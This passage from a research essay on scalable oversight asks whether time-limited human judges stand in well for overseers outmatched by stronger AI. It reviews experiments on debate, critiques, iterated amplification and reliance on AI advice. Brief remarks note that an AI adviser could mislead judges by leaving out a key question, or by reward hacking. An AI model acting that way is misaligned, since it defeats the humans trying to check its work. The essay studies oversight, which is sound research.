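| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 16.3 → 12.6 |

Accuracy rose at each stage, and in four of the five tasks people needed less time to judge critiques than to answer. But the person judging two critiques also benefits from the work of four others. A vote among five people who each answer alone takes about the same total effort, so it is a fairer comparison. Judging critiques beat this vote by 1.6 to 8.8 points. One question is worth 1.6 points, so only the gain in mathematics is clearly more than a few questions.

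The researchers then replaced the earlier participants with Qwen2.5 models, on mathematics and English questions that were too hard for most of the annotators. People alone scored 44% in mathematics and 34% in English. After reading two critiques by the larger model, they scored 70% and 64%. The model's critiques were right 62% and 66% of the time, so people did better than the critiques in mathematics and slightly worse in English. With 64 questions, chance could easily explain either difference.

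The 20-minute limit in these experiments mostly kept the work on schedule. It didn't imitate a future gap between overseer and model, or ordinary haste. Some average times exceeded it, including 23 minutes for answering the mathematics questions alone. The annotators' main disadvantage was in ability. In the first experiment, the English passages had only 400 to 450 words, and people spent an average of 18 minutes on each question, including writing up their reasoning, but still got half of the questions wrong. Few had passed the examination the questions came from.

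The same is true of the 20-minute timer used by Recchia and colleagues, whose participants mainly lacked specialist knowledge. If people have enough time to use their skills, we can learn more about outmatched judges from experiments like these than from ones that set a strict limit on an easy task.

Wen, Lou and colleagues also had AI models perform every stage, and the models gained little from the extra rounds of critique. Given one right and one wrong answer, Gemma 2 9B chose correctly 42% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B 56%. The human results suggest that people can use critiques better than these small models could in 2025, so a test with only small AI judges might have led researchers to reject a method that helps people.

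## Would more time close the gap?

The case for time limits assumes that a judge who runs out of time is a good guide to one who couldn't follow a system's reasoning however long they had. How plausible this is depends on what makes the system stronger than its overseer, and on whether people can break a judgement that is too hard for them into pieces they can manage.

### Speed and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of intellect far above the human level. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom expects it to solve some problems that a merely fast mind could not solve in practice.

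If a system's only advantage over its overseer is speed, the gap between them is one of time. Suppose a system does a year's worth of ordinary bookkeeping in a minute. An auditor could check only a tiny part of it in an afternoon, but could check every entry in a year, because a human bookkeeper could have made each one. Experimenters can imitate this gap fairly well by limiting judges' time. For example, a reader who gets 90 seconds with a 20-minute story has about a thirteenth of the time needed to read it.

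Differences in quality are harder to imitate with a time limit, which becomes clear when different judges have plenty of time. A slow reader who reads 50 words a minute needs an hour and 40 minutes for a 5,000-word story, and with a week should do about as well as anyone else.

Someone who has never learned algebra could spend a year studying a short algebraic proof that n³ − n is always divisible by 6. They could try numbers and would find that 2 gives 6, 3 gives 24 and 4 gives 60. After a year they might be sure that the claim is true, but they still couldn't tell whether the proof is valid. An unusually gifted person might reinvent algebra, but most people would need a teacher, and with one they could probably follow the proof within weeks.

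A judge can also lack a single concept that the other side uses. Suppose two debaters disagree about which hospital is better, and both cite these survival figures:

| Patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 99 of 100 (99%) | 873 of 900 (97%) |
| Severe cases | 720 of 900 (80%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| All patients | 819 of 1,000 (82%) | 943 of 1,000 (94%) |

Hospital A does better with both kinds of patient, but looks worse overall because it takes most of the severe cases. A judge who doesn't know that the mix of patients can distort an average might check every figure, find no mistake and choose B. Another hour of checking wouldn't help this judge, but a two-minute explanation of the distortion might.

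People close many gaps in ability by studying, as every doctor has done. The effect of extra time therefore depends heavily on how the judge spends it, especially on whether the judge is taught. Limiting the time to read a story doesn't test the effect of teaching, because the reader already knows every concept the story requires.

### Many short judgements in place of a long one

Time-limited experiments could still be informative about gaps in ability if hard judgements split into short steps that ordinary people can check. Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems, iterated amplification, relies on this kind of splitting. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In the version that works by imitation, it goes roughly like this:

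1. Researchers train an AI assistant to answer questions as a person would after ten minutes of thought.
2. A person receives a question that is too hard for ten minutes. They write easier subquestions, send each to a copy of the assistant, and combine the replies.
3. The researchers train a new assistant to give the answers that this whole team would give.
4. The person works with copies of the new assistant on still harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

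After several cycles, each answer represents a tree of short judgements. If every question leads to three subquestions and the tree has eight levels below the top, it contains 9,841 judgements. At ten minutes each, that is about 1,640 hours, or roughly a working year, though nobody thinks for more than ten minutes.

Ten-minute tasks also have a practical advantage. A reader commenting on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a post about one of the experiments described below, points out that researchers can collect many samples of what people do in ten minutes but few of what they do in ten years.

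If this approach works, the person with ten minutes is both a stand-in for the future system's overseer and a part of that system, one that experimenters can test today. The formal theory of debate depends on similar splitting.

### Ten minutes per programmer

Ought (2018), a research non-profit, built a web app called Relay to study how people work under strict time limits. Each participant had, for example, ten minutes to improve a shared workspace before the next person took over.

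Goldhaber and Evans (2020) describe programmers using it on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles solved by writing code. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The groups spent an average of 72 minutes on each problem they started. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so a single person would probably have solved many more in the same total time.

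In the longest chain, 41 players spent a total of almost seven hours on one problem. Nobody found a mistake in a single line of code, because ten minutes was too short to understand enough of the program. One player recalled opening some problems to find a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

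Goldhaber and Evans didn't rigorously compare the two ways of working, and most players tried only a few problems, so a practised team might do much better. Passing work along a chain is also a poor test of amplification, which sends separate subquestions to separate workers. An AI assistant can read ten pages in seconds, so it would mainly be the human participants who needed time to catch up.

### One step of an argument per judge

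Judging an argument that somebody has already broken down should be easier than solving a problem from scratch. Ought (2020) tested this with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert, who had read the whole review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined each step.

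Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if all of its steps passed. The judges had no strict time limit, but they couldn't see the review or the rest of the argument.

People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With arguments of about four steps, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly, or 69%. It accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but missed the other 14 true ones. This modest success is uncertain because Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the results. Three other choices of cut-offs gave accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67%.

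Some of the mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but meant immature people in their twenties. Remarks throughout the review made this clear, including one that a character was a college graduate, but the opposing expert struggled to fit them into a short quotation. A judge who had read the whole review would probably have noticed the mistake, and a typical review of 5,000 characters takes three or four minutes to read.

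In other cases, a true claim failed because the evidence for it was indirect. A critic may convey that a film is good by describing several scenes warmly, without ever saying so. Ought expects larger trees to help in these cases because they leave room for more of the evidence.

Larger trees would need much more reliable judges, however, if every step has to pass. Suppose that judges accept a sound step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps. A true claim with four sound steps then passes 66% of the time, and one with 30 passes only 4%. For the longer argument to pass 90% of the time, judges would have to accept each sound step 99.65% of the time. Debate avoids some of this problem because the judge has to rule only on the step in dispute.

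### Insights that may not split

People divide up a huge amount of work, on assembly lines for example. But supervision could still fail if even one in 1,000 important judgements about a system can't be split into steps that people can check, because a serious error could go unnoticed in that one.

Splitting a question also takes understanding. In the hospital example, somebody has to think to ask whether one hospital's patients were sicker. A person who lacks the concept will write subquestions about the arithmetic and get correct answers to all of them. A more capable assistant could suggest the right subquestion, but the person still has to recognise why it matters, and an assistant trying to mislead them could leave it out.

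A year of thinking about a problem is partly a series of short thoughts, but the person's understanding also changes during that year in ways they never write down. In a relay, the next worker gets only the notes. Whether notes can convey enough probably depends on the subject, and neither of Ought's experiments involved a subject that took years to learn.

### Half an hour with the web

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence about specialist subjects in *GPQA*, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognised. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use the web freely.

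Guessing among four options would give 25%. With half an hour and web access, non-specialists therefore closed only about a fifth of the gap between guessing and the specialists' score. By comparison, QuALITY's untimed readers answered about nine in ten questions correctly after roughly three minutes on each.

This is strong evidence that a moderate amount of extra time doesn't close an ability gap in science. It fits the results of Recchia and colleagues, whose participants gained little from 20 minutes of research on surgery and law. Enough time might still close the gap, since many of the non-specialists could presumably have earned a doctorate in the other field. But that would take thousands of hours and a great deal of teaching, which an experimenter can't simulate by letting a reader keep a story for longer.

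The result also doesn't refute the splitting defence, because nobody broke the questions into steps for the non-specialists. Testing that defence requires experiments in which a more capable adviser helps a judge who can already see all the material.

### Debates in which nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues compared information gaps with ability gaps directly, using AI models as debaters and judges. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. Five others, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge, had no hidden text, and the last involved images that both the debaters and the judge could see. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater, and the judges ranged from a much weaker model to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

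The table compares the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered the question without the hidden text or any help.

| Judge | Debaters had a hidden text | No text was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as debaters) | Better | Worse |

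GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges for oversight, because Gemma was probably too weak to use the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than its advisers when nothing was hidden. Debate clearly helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 with the information gap, but it helped them little or not at all with the ability gap. GPT-3.5's gain on the ability gap is weak evidence, because a p-value of 0.037 is not very surprising among several comparisons.

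Kenton and colleagues also let the judge reason in writing before it answered, which is similar to giving it more time. This either lowered its accuracy or made no significant difference. They suspect that a weak judge that does its own reasoning attends less to the better reasoning in the debate. Reducing the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

An appendix to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports a similar failure. Before settling on stories hidden from the judge, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 argue both sides of questions from exams such as MMLU, with the weaker Claude 2 as judge. Claude 2 did no better with the arguments than without them, even though debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which should have made judging easier. Khan and colleagues thought the judge's own reasoning was the bottleneck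 and that the experiment would be worth repeating with better models.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 study, suggests that they were right. In it, a strong model proposes a solution, and a critic, which is another copy of the model, agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The study compares this setup with consultancy, which has no critic. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

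| Task | Debater and judge | Share each solves alone | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

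The two puzzle results are the best evidence here that debate can help across a gap in ability. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles on its own, but the critic made it a much better judge of solutions. The gain in the top row is less certain, because it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a programming task that illustrates the splitting defence well. The program is given a number of nodes and a total, and has to build a tree that matches both, if one exists. A tree is a diagram of nodes branching out from a root. Each node's count includes itself and every node below it, and the total is the sum of these counts.

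The proposed program rejected only totals smaller than the number of nodes. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and a trivial case, and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1, and offered the case of three nodes and a total of 3. The root counts 3 and two nodes directly below it count 1 each, so the total can't be less than 5. The judge checked this small example and rejected the program, without having to solve the whole problem.

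In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge rejected the objection, citing a special rule for zero that the program did not contain. It could have checked this by reading a few lines of code. The case came from one of the two pairings where debate didn't help. When Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from that pairing, the judge had done its own checking in 82% of them after a full consultancy but only 31% after a full debate.

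So splitting a judgement helps only if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks what the critic points out. Elasky and colleagues drew this conclusion from only five pairings, in subjects where a program can mark the answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that in subjects without a clear right answer, judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones.

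In the experiment by Carro and colleagues on unfamiliar scientific topics, people also gained from debates without hidden text. Some of those judges then discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes. The extra time did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Combining separate verdicts by majority vote worked better, and the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. The study's AI judges are less informative about ability gaps because, without instructions to hold particular beliefs, the five commercial models were already right 85% to 93% of the time before they read a debate.

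Jiang and colleagues model the extreme case mathematically. They assume that a judge with no ability picks between two opposing answers at random, and so is right half the time after a debate. They prove that a weak judge does better if the two advisers try to resolve their disagreement than if they compete, provided both advisers are reasonably well calibrated. But the judge then has to trust the advisers' confidence, which is risky if either has learned to mislead.

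### Two mathematical results from 2026

Recent mathematics offers a test outside the laboratory. AI systems have solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and people have then had to judge the solutions.

In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The conjecture concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so no single arrangement of points could have refuted it, and the mathematicians had to follow a general argument.

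Those nine people needed only time to judge the proof. Nobody had found a disproof in 80 years, but specialists could follow one once they had it and enough time to work through it. Most other people lack the ability to follow the same proof, even with a free month. Whether time is a good substitute for ability therefore depends on the judge as well as the system.

The other result concerns the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that a map made of polynomials can always be reversed by another such map if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) reverses it. The determinant here measures how the map stretches areas near a point.

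A counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that it is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A student who knows some calculus can verify such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and then checking that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed.

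The ability gap here was in finding the example. Someone trying one map after another would probably never have found it, even after a very long time. There was hardly any gap in judging it, and overseers only need to judge.

Both cases are favourable to human judges, partly because of how they came to be known. Mathematicians accept a result once somebody has checked it, so the accepted results don't show how often a system produces correct work that nobody can follow. A computer could still check such work if it were a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language. An overseer judging a plan for a new drug or a change in economic policy has no program that can do this, and would need to find steps in the argument that people can understand.

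## Do rushed judges err like outmatched ones?

Two people are thinking of buying the same house, and each gets a 30-page survey. One has time to read only two pages and misses the paragraph about stepped cracks in the brickwork. The other reads everything but doesn't know that such cracks can be a sign of subsidence. Both may buy a house that is sinking, but the first buyer knows that 28 pages are unread and can ask for another day, while the second has no particular reason to worry.

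Using time limits as a stand-in assumes that rushed judges fail in the same ways as outmatched ones. But even if both made the same number of mistakes, they could differ in whether they notice that something is missing.

In Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. They had five or ten seconds per bag. After a brief flash of the whole image, they could see only the part under a small window that they moved with the mouse, which let the researchers measure how much each person left unexamined. People with five seconds were worse at detecting weapons, and when a bag contained no weapon, they uncovered less of it before deciding. Someone who clears a bag after searching only part of it can at least know that they haven't seen the rest.

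### How sure people were of their answers

The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues included both kinds of gap. Participants had a five-minute limit on QuALITY stories and lacked knowledge of the subjects in the MMLU exam questions. They rated their confidence in each answer on a five-step scale from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%.

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
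| Timed stories, alone | 38% | 48.6% | 17 |
| Exam questions, alone | 54% | 57.2% | 6 |
| Timed stories, with the model | 75% | 76.8% | 7 |
| Exam questions, with the model | 80% | 75.4% | 12 |

Calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. If people are right 39% of the time when they choose the 42% step, that step has an error of three percentage points. The figure in the table averages the errors of all five steps.

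The rushed readers underestimated themselves by about 11 points. They evidently knew that they hadn't read the story, but underestimated how much they had picked up from a quick search or from the wording of the options. The people answering exam questions alone judged their own performance quite well. Their lack of knowledge didn't make them overconfident, perhaps because people who have never studied property law are usually aware that they haven't.

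Overconfidence appeared only when the exam group had the model's help. Their confidence rose by 26 points and their accuracy by 18, which left them about five points too confident. The readers' confidence rose by 37 points and their accuracy by 28, so the model inflated confidence by about the same amount in both groups. The readers still ended up close to the right level because they had started far below it.

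Four people per task are too few to establish a general difference between rushed and outmatched judges. Each person answered 100 questions alone, so the accuracies are fairly stable. But some people habitually choose low numbers on a confidence scale, and one or two such people among the readers could account for much of the 16-point difference in unaided confidence. The two tasks also had different participants and very different questions. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which may have helped them adjust their confidence.

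The comparison shows that people under a time limit can be well aware that they are short of evidence, but other experiments suggest that they aren't always. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. The published averages imply that unaided accuracy was 67.6% with ten seconds and 62.8% with two, but people were about equally confident in all three conditions. This may be because two seconds is long enough to see both faces, so nothing seems to be missing. A reader who can see that most of a story is still below the bottom of the screen has a much clearer sign that evidence is missing.

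### Less time to use the help

A time limit affects a judge who receives help in two ways. The judge learns less alone, so the help can add more, but the judge also has less time to question the adviser and to read and check the replies. An ability gap doesn't have this second effect, since a layperson with a free week can question an expert system at length.

Both effects were probably at work in the sandwiching experiment. Conversations about the timed stories averaged 6.3 turns and 0.1 restarts, compared with 10.9 turns and 2.0 restarts for the exam questions, which had no time limit. The exam group often cross-examined the model by asking about each answer option in a fresh conversation. The readers rarely did this, and Bowman and colleagues suggest that the time limit may be the reason. At 6.3 turns, the five-minute limit allowed less than 50 seconds a turn, including any time spent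 searching the story.

The time limit may not explain the whole difference. The readers could check the model's claims against the text, so they had less need to cross-examine it.

The face-matching experiment comes close to isolating the first effect, because it limited only the time people had to look at the photographs. After answering, they saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which was right 92.3% of the time, and could then take as long as they liked to reconsider. The system's help raised accuracy by about 15 points for people who had seen the faces for two seconds and by about 12 points for those who had seen them for ten, so the same help looked more valuable when the judges were weaker.

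The second effect can work in the opposite direction. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Cao and colleagues, who gave people less time to reconsider an answer after seeing an AI recommendation. This usually made people rely on the recommendation less.

Limits of hours rather than seconds also change how people use AI tools. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. With one hour, developers reused the AI's output directly in 25.6% of their interactions and rejected it in 15.6%. With four hours, the figures were 11.9% and 22.8%. The researchers also had a language model reconstruct how an average person would have done the work without AI, and estimated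 from this that AI saved 45% of the steps in the one-hour projects and 31% in the four-hour ones. Simpler measures, such as the share of the code that the AI had written, showed no significant difference.

### Does haste make people follow bad advice?

Swaroop and colleagues tested this with logic puzzles in which people had to choose a medicine for a sick alien, using its symptoms and a list of rules. Everything they needed was on the screen, so lack of time was nearly their only handicap. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

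In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either without a clock or with timers, including one that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half a point towards accuracy, and doing so on the AI's recommendation counted as following poor advice.

| | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Followed poor advice, no timer | Followed poor advice, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
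| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| AI's advice shown first | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| AI's advice shown after own answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

When the advice came first, people under time pressure followed poor advice much more often (p = 0.008). But the AI also seemed to help them more. It raised accuracy by 11 points without a timer and by 23 points with one, mainly because people working alone did much worse under pressure. An experimenter who looked only at the gain would think the timed group had used the AI better, although it was less able to reject the AI's mistakes.

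An earlier experiment by the same group had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without timers. It found no significant increase in following poor advice (51% without timers and 56% with them). People who had worked with timers seem to have kept rushing once the timers were gone. Such a carryover would mislead researchers who lift a time limit to see what the same judge would have done with more time. The judge may need a fresh start, or should do the untimed questions first.

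Time pressure affects specialists too, though less strongly. In Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Reliance on the AI, measured from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

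The AI's errors overturned correct judgements in 7% of AI-assisted estimates, both with and without the countdown. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with only 19 such cases in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance. The face-matching study also found that time pressure didn't significantly increase acceptance of the system's errors, but it included only two errors per condition, so it could have missed an increase.

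Haste can even make people use good advice less. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 crowdworkers judge whether hotel reviews were fake. People are right only about 55% of the time on this task, so participants were likely to struggle even without a time limit. They gave an answer, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. In one condition, they earned a bonus only if they were right within 30 seconds. This made them less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and less likely to keep their own when the AI was wrong. The effect was clearest when the advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT. Participants with the time limit took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 in the other conditions, so they hurried more than the limit required.

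People also differ in how they respond to haste. In the alien puzzles, those who often followed poor advice in the first half of the session usually did so in the second half, but Swaroop and colleagues found no personality trait that clearly predicted this. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. One judge who habitually follows advice could therefore noticeably change the result of an oversight experiment with only four judges.

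Knowing that they are unsure does little to protect judges if the easiest response is to accept the adviser's answer. In the face-matching study, when people said they were guessing and then saw a wrong verdict, they switched to it 33% of the time, compared with 7% when they felt certain. A rushed judge who knows they have read too little may therefore be easier to mislead than one who doesn't.

### Errors that more time doesn't catch

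In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the time available and also included cases where people probably knew no more than the AI. They trained 47 people to predict whether a student would pass a course from ten facts, such as past failures and absences. Participants then saw the AI's prediction for each of 36 students and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to make their own. They couldn't move on early, so they gained nothing by rushing.

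For eight of the students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction by the AI. They chose cases where someone who had learned the task should have been able to notice the mistake. People disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had ten seconds and 67% when they had 25.

The AI had made seven mistakes of its own on the other 28 students. People disagreed with only about 10% of its predictions on this group, whether they had 10 seconds or 25. Even if every disagreement was justified, they accepted most of the seven mistakes. More time helped people use knowledge they had, but made little difference where they had nothing to add. This isn't a clean test of an ability gap, because some students' results may have been impossible for anyone to predict from ten facts. Still, someone overseeing a more capable model would often, like these participants, lack the knowledge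 to catch its mistakes.

Two other studies are consistent with this. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports that people with more at stake deliberated longer yet tended to defer to wrong AI advice more often, though it describes this only as a trend, and the higher stakes may have changed more than the time people took. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowdworkers on tutoring decisions. Expertise gave some protection when the AI suggested a wrong label, but the tutors were still wrong 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the crowdworkers.

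### Which way a time limit biases the result

A time limit can make an oversight method look less useful than it would be to an unhurried judge who lacks ability. This is most likely with methods that take many steps, such as cross-examining a model or following a long debate. Even if judges with five minutes gain nothing from such a method, a layperson with a free afternoon might. A null result under a tight limit is therefore weak evidence against the method unless the judges had enough time to use it.

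Haste could also exaggerate the advantage of debate over consultancy. If hurried people are more inclined to accept whatever a single adviser recommends, a consultant defending a wrong answer will persuade them more often. Judges in a debate can't do this, because the two debaters recommend different answers. Giving judges more time might then shrink debate's lead, even if they knew no more about the subject.

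In other ways, a time limit can make oversight look better. A hurried reader may recognise the decisive sentence as soon as a debater quotes it, whereas an outmatched judge may miss its significance. Rushed judges may also know better when to abstain.

Suppose that two judges are each right on 70% of questions with two options. The first is rushed. On 40% of the questions, this judge finds the decisive passage and answers correctly, and on the rest guesses:

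0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%

Suppose one judge runs out of time to read everything and has to guess on some questions. If allowed to abstain, this judge skips those questions, and every remaining answer is right. A second judge reads everything but misunderstands some of it, and feels equally sure of every answer. This judge never abstains and is wrong 30% of the time. An experiment with the first kind of judge would make abstaining look like an excellent safeguard, although it would not help the second.

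Real judges under time limits have not abstained nearly this well. In the two-turn debate study by Parrish and colleagues, the stricter payment scheme raised abstentions in the opening round from 8% to 23% among judges who saw no arguments. The share of correct answers fell by 11.5 points and the share of wrong ones by 3.4, so the judges gave up more than three correct answers for each wrong one they avoided. Had they abstained at random, they would have given up a little over four for each wrong one. The comparison between the two schemes is rough, and the time limit was so loose that these judges may not have felt they had left much unread.

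Experimenters could separate the two kinds of error by recording which passages judges open and how confident they are. If a judge reads the decisive passage and still answers wrongly with full confidence, more time would probably not have helped. If the judge never reaches the passage, the time limit alone may explain the mistake.

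## Varying the time budget to measure oversight across gap sizes

An experimenter can vary the time limit to simulate gaps of different sizes. Some judges get one minute with a story, others get five minutes or an hour, and the experimenter measures how often each group is right with and without help. If debate closed half of the gap for judges with 15 minutes but none of it for judges with one minute, that would suggest it stops working once models are far enough ahead. Scalable oversight needs methods that keep working as the gap grows, so the trend across several time limits is more useful than the result at any one.

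### The existing results side by side

Different studies have given people anything from 45 seconds to about an hour with a QuALITY story. Some offered four answers and others two, so the raw accuracies aren't comparable. A standard correction for guessing is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score. With four options, 48.6% becomes (0.486 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.31, and 93.5% becomes 0.91.

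| Time with the text | Study | Options | Help | Readers | Accuracy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | Pang and colleagues | 4 | None | Qualified crowdworkers | 48.2% | 0.31 |
| 60, 90 or 120 seconds | Parrish and colleagues, pilot | 2 | Varied | Pilot crowdworkers | Chart only | – |
| 90 seconds | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 2 | None | Crowdworkers | About 67% | 0.34 |
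| 90 seconds | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 2 | Quotations | Crowdworkers | About 73% | 0.46 |
| 5 minutes | Bowman and colleagues | 4 | None | Four contractors | 48.6% | 0.31 |
| 5 minutes | Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 2, or abstain | Quotations | Selected freelancers | 81.4% of answers given | 0.63 |
| No limit | Pang and colleagues | 4 | None | Qualified crowdworkers, individually | 91.2% | 0.88 |
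| No limit | Pang and colleagues | 4 | None | Majority of three crowdworkers | 93.5% | 0.91 |

The rows show no benefit from four extra minutes with a story, probably because they differ in too many other ways. For example, the 45-second readers earned a bonus for correct answers, and the five-minute readers didn't. The 90-second study used only questions with a wrong answer that had already tempted many readers. The last five-minute row leaves out questions on which the judge abstained, which were probably harder than average.

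Practice and differences between people can also outweigh the effect of the time limit. Practice during speed validation raised the corrected score from 0.19 to 0.45 under the same 45-second limit. The fast five-minute reader whom Bowman and colleagues excluded would have a corrected score of 0.85.

The correction is also rough. It assumes that people who don't know the answer pick at random, but the wording of the options offers clues. If guessing without the stories would actually score 43.3%, as a language model did, the 45-second readers' corrected score falls from 0.31 to 0.09.

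We can safely conclude from the table only that accuracy is much higher with no time limit than with a limit of five minutes or less. Nobody has measured where in between accuracy rises, so the table does not give a curve of accuracy against time.

### Performance gap recovered

To compare the value of help at different settings, experimenters can use the performance gap recovered (PGR). The measure comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study at OpenAI in which no people did any judging. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels, and trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers to find out the best it could do. They calculated PGR as

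(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

Burns and colleagues varied the gap by pairing models of many sizes, and found that its effect on PGR depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, PGR rose as the strong model grew. On chess puzzles it fell, from over 40% for some small gaps to nearly zero with the weakest supervisors. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, PGR was usually around 10%. Testing only one pair of models would not have revealed the opposite trends on language tasks and chess.

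In an experiment with judges, the unaided baseline takes the place of the weak model. For the five-minute sandwiching study, this gives

(76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) = 63%

The result is 66% if the ceiling is the individual readers' 91.2% instead of the majority vote's 93.5%. Correcting all three accuracies for guessing doesn't change the ratio, because the correction shifts and scales them equally. This makes it easier to compare studies that use two options with studies that use four.

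PGR becomes unreliable as the judge's time increases, because the baseline approaches the ceiling and the gap used as the divisor becomes small. Suppose that help always closes exactly half of the gap, the ceiling is known to be 93.5%, and the accuracies with and without help each have a standard error of two points, which is typical of about 470 independent judgements.

| Unaided accuracy | Gap to the ceiling | Range in which the measured PGR would usually fall |
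|---|---|---|
| 48.6% | 44.9 points | 40% to 60% |
| 73.5% | 20 points | 28% to 72% |
| 83.5% | 10 points | 6% to 94% |
| 88.5% | 5 points | −38% to 138% |

An error in the ceiling distorts the result similarly. If help raises judges' accuracy from 88% to 91%, it closes 55% of the gap to a ceiling of 93.5%, but 94% of the gap to a ceiling of 91.2%.

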